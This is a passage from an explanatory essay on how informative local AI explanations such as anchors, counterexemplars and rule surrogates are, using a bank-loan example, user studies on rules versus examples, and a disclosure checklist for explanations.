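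| Anchor with exceptions | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | A tree of any depth |
| Some counter-exemplar | A tree of any depth or any differentiable function | A tree of limited depth, or a Lipschitz function if the output at the counter-exemplar is known |
| The nearest counter-exemplar | – | A tree of any depth or any differentiable function |

To illustrate the proof for anchors with exceptions, suppose that, according to an anchor, the bank's model refuses 95% of applicants aged 25 or under. For any 1,000 applicants, we can choose each decision by tossing a coin. A tree of unlimited depth can put each of these applicants in a leaf that almost nobody else falls into, and give that leaf the decision chosen by the coin. It can then set the decisions for everyone else so that it refuses exactly 95% of applicants aged 25 or under. The tree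 satisfies the anchor and matches all 1,000 tosses, so the anchor has not reduced the complexity.

A tree with three levels has at most eight leaves. If it needs all eight to match the tosses, it has none left to adjust the overall share of refusals. The anchor then rules out some patterns that were possible before, so the complexity falls.

An anchor without exceptions is informative even for trees of unlimited depth. Suppose positive outputs mean approval, and a rule that always leads to a refusal covers 20% of applicants. For half of those applicants, the coin flip assigns approval, but the model must refuse, so its best possible output is just below 0. The complexity for a single random applicant therefore falls from 1 to 0.9. The rules that Ignatiev and colleagues verified with a solver are anchors of this kind, but sampling alone can't prove that a rule has no exceptions.

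A counter-exemplar has a similar limitation. If the model could be any differentiable function, one approved applicant doesn't show whether anyone else would be approved, because the output can rise and fall again within an arbitrarily small distance. If the model is Lipschitz with L = 4 and its output for the counter-exemplar is 0.2, every applicant within a distance of 0.2/4 = 0.05 must also get the loan. But if the clerk learns only that the counter-exemplar was approved, the output could be 0.0001, and the guaranteed region would be tiny.

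The nearest counter-exemplar is informative because every closer input must get the same decision as x. Practical searches can miss it. Even growing spheres, which searches outwards from x in thin shells, tests only a sample of points in each shell.

For models that aren't simple, Günther and colleagues suggest attaching a guarantee that covers a region. An explanation E is locally stable with radius r and rate δ if, for any two inputs y and z within r of x,

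distance between E(y) and E(z) ≤ δ × distance between y and z.

Suppose a model has one feature, its slope at x is 2, and the developer certifies δ = 1 within a radius of 0.5. The slope then stays between 1.5 and 2.5 throughout that region, and raising the feature from x by 0.5 increases the output by between 0.875 and 1.125. Without the certificate, the slope at x would not bound the effect of a change that size. Queries alone can't establish such a certificate, because the slope could change between any two of them. The certificate has to come from knowledge of the model's internals or from a formal proof.

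### What remains for smaller aims

Günther and colleagues conclude that "one cannot deduce any tangible information" from current local explanations unless there are assurances of simplicity or stability. They doubt that such explanations are suitable for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses, including under the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation.

The conclusion about information is stronger than the theorem for anchors supports. Every model that satisfies the anchor in the example refuses 95% of applicants aged 25 or under, so refusal is the best guess for a random applicant in that group, even though the Rademacher complexity is still 1. Rademacher complexity reflects which patterns of decisions are still possible, not how common each decision is. By this standard, if the fields vary continuously and no new applicant exactly matches an old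 one, even the model's decisions on a million past applicants would be uninformative about a tree of unlimited depth. However, the anchor doesn't guarantee the decision for any particular new applicant, which may be what that applicant cares about.

Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that a local explanation only has to account for one decision. They reply that explanation methods also probe the model at other inputs, so an explanation necessarily restricts how the model can behave there. They want to judge whole methods, which requires looking at how explanations of different inputs relate. This is reasonable for choosing a method, but some users only need to establish a single fact.

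Suppose, for example, that a tester looking for a bug finds two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and the model approves one and refuses the other. Those two queries prove that sex can change the decision. Similarly, if the model approves the clerk's application with an income of 905, the clerk can rely on that result as long as the bank keeps the model and the other fields stay the same. Neither conclusion depends on how complex the model is or how it treats other applications.

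Failing to find a bug is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose sex changes the decision for one applicant in 1,000, and an explanation always reveals this for the applicants affected. A tester who examines 100 random applicants would still miss the problem about 90% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester would need to examine about 3,000 applicants.

### Feeling informed and predicting the model

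Even a correct and informative explanation may not help its reader. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) compared rules with examples, using an invented system that advises people with type 1 diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual. The participants didn't have diabetes but imagined that they did.

In one experiment, 45 people studied a system's advice in 18 situations. Some saw rules that stated the threshold behind the advice, such as advising a higher dose when the temperature was above 26 degrees. Others saw two past situations, one on each side of the decision boundary, and a control group saw no explanation. Everyone then predicted the system's advice in 30 new situations and named the factor that decided it.

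People who had seen rules named the deciding factor more accurately than those who had seen examples or the control group. Their felt understanding of the system was also higher than the control group's. But neither rules nor examples significantly improved predictions of the system's advice. Across all participants, felt understanding had practically no correlation with correct predictions (−0.007).

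Another 45 people used a version of the system that was wrong a third of the time, after practice rounds that showed them when it was wrong. Both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often but did not significantly increase the number of correct decisions.

These experiments had only about 15 people per group, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The advice may also have been too intuitive, since people without explanations already named the deciding factor nearly 70% of the time, versus 33% by guessing. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand for a system whose rules they had set, so a surrogate's errors can't explain the results.

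In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of such errors by asking 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify time-series charts. Each chart had a highlighted region that was supposed to show what the AI had used. This region overlapped with the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback and then 20 without it.

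People predicted less accurately when the overlap of highlighted regions was 70% or 55% than when it was 100%. Accuracy did not fall further between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants scored well above chance, and some who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Participants' ratings of their own understanding matched their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, so readers of a flawed explanation can't rely on feeling that they understand it. Small improvements in fidelity may also make no difference to readers, although the overlap of highlighted regions differs from a surrogate's agreement with a model.

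The best format seems to depend on the model and the task. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict a neural network's decisions about wine quality or mushrooms. Weights helped most with the wines, where the relationships were close to linear, while rules helped most with the mushrooms, where they were not. People found rules harder to apply from memory than weights. They also found it harder to change an input to flip a decision than to predict one. The explanations described the whole network, so the results may not carry over to explanations of single decisions. Bin Rawshan and colleagues note that earlier comparisons disagree too. The test with 26 students favoured Anchors in some tasks, but broader studies found LIME more helpful than rules.

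Trust varies just as much. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, includes one in which people trusted rules more than examples when making decisions, but trusted examples more in simplified test tasks. The two formats did not differ significantly in how well people and the AI performed together.

Counterfactual explanations can be confusing, though they are a natural choice for a refused applicant. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a loan experiment in which people understood counterfactuals less well than lists of important features. Six participants still called the counterfactuals helpful and easy to read, while twelve praised the rules and eleven the examples.

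### What to disclose about the neighbourhood

A reader can't tell from a rule alone which inputs it describes or how a program generated them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for published explanations. It includes the model and the output being explained, the definition of a feature, the perturbation distribution, the sampling design, and the number of samples and random seeds. It also requires a check that the explanation depends on the model, measures of faithfulness and stability, and any known failure modes that may apply.

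The checklist is a proposal rather than an agreed standard, and it covers methods that give each feature a score. Rules and counterfactuals need more details. The table applies part of the checklist to an invented LORE explanation for the clerk and adds three rows for rules at the end.

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Model, output and features | The bank's March model; approval or refusal; job, age and income |
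| Perturbation distribution | Genetic search around the clerk; each new value comes from last year's applicants, one field at a time |
| Samples and seeds | 1,000 neighbours after 10 generations; seeds 1 to 10 |
| Stability | The income threshold ranged from 890 to 1,020 over ten runs |
| Faithfulness | The tree agreed with the model on 99% of the neighbours used to fit it, 97% of fresh ones and 84% of 600 similar real applicants |
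| Known failure modes | Age and income are correlated, but the search changes them separately |
| Balance of decisions | 50% refusals among the neighbours; 95% among similar real applicants |
| Precision and coverage | 91% and 12%, measured on last year's applicants |
| Test of the counterfactual | With the other fields unchanged, the model refuses the clerk at 900 and approves at 905 |

The range of thresholds and the gap between 99% and 84% would give a reader reason not to apply the rule to other people without checking it. The clerk can still rely on the last row, because it comes directly from the bank's model.

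These details also help when two explanations conflict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing how they fill in missing features and estimating the sampling error of each. If one analyst draws incomes from all applicants and another only from clerks, their explanations can differ even if both are accurate for their own samples.
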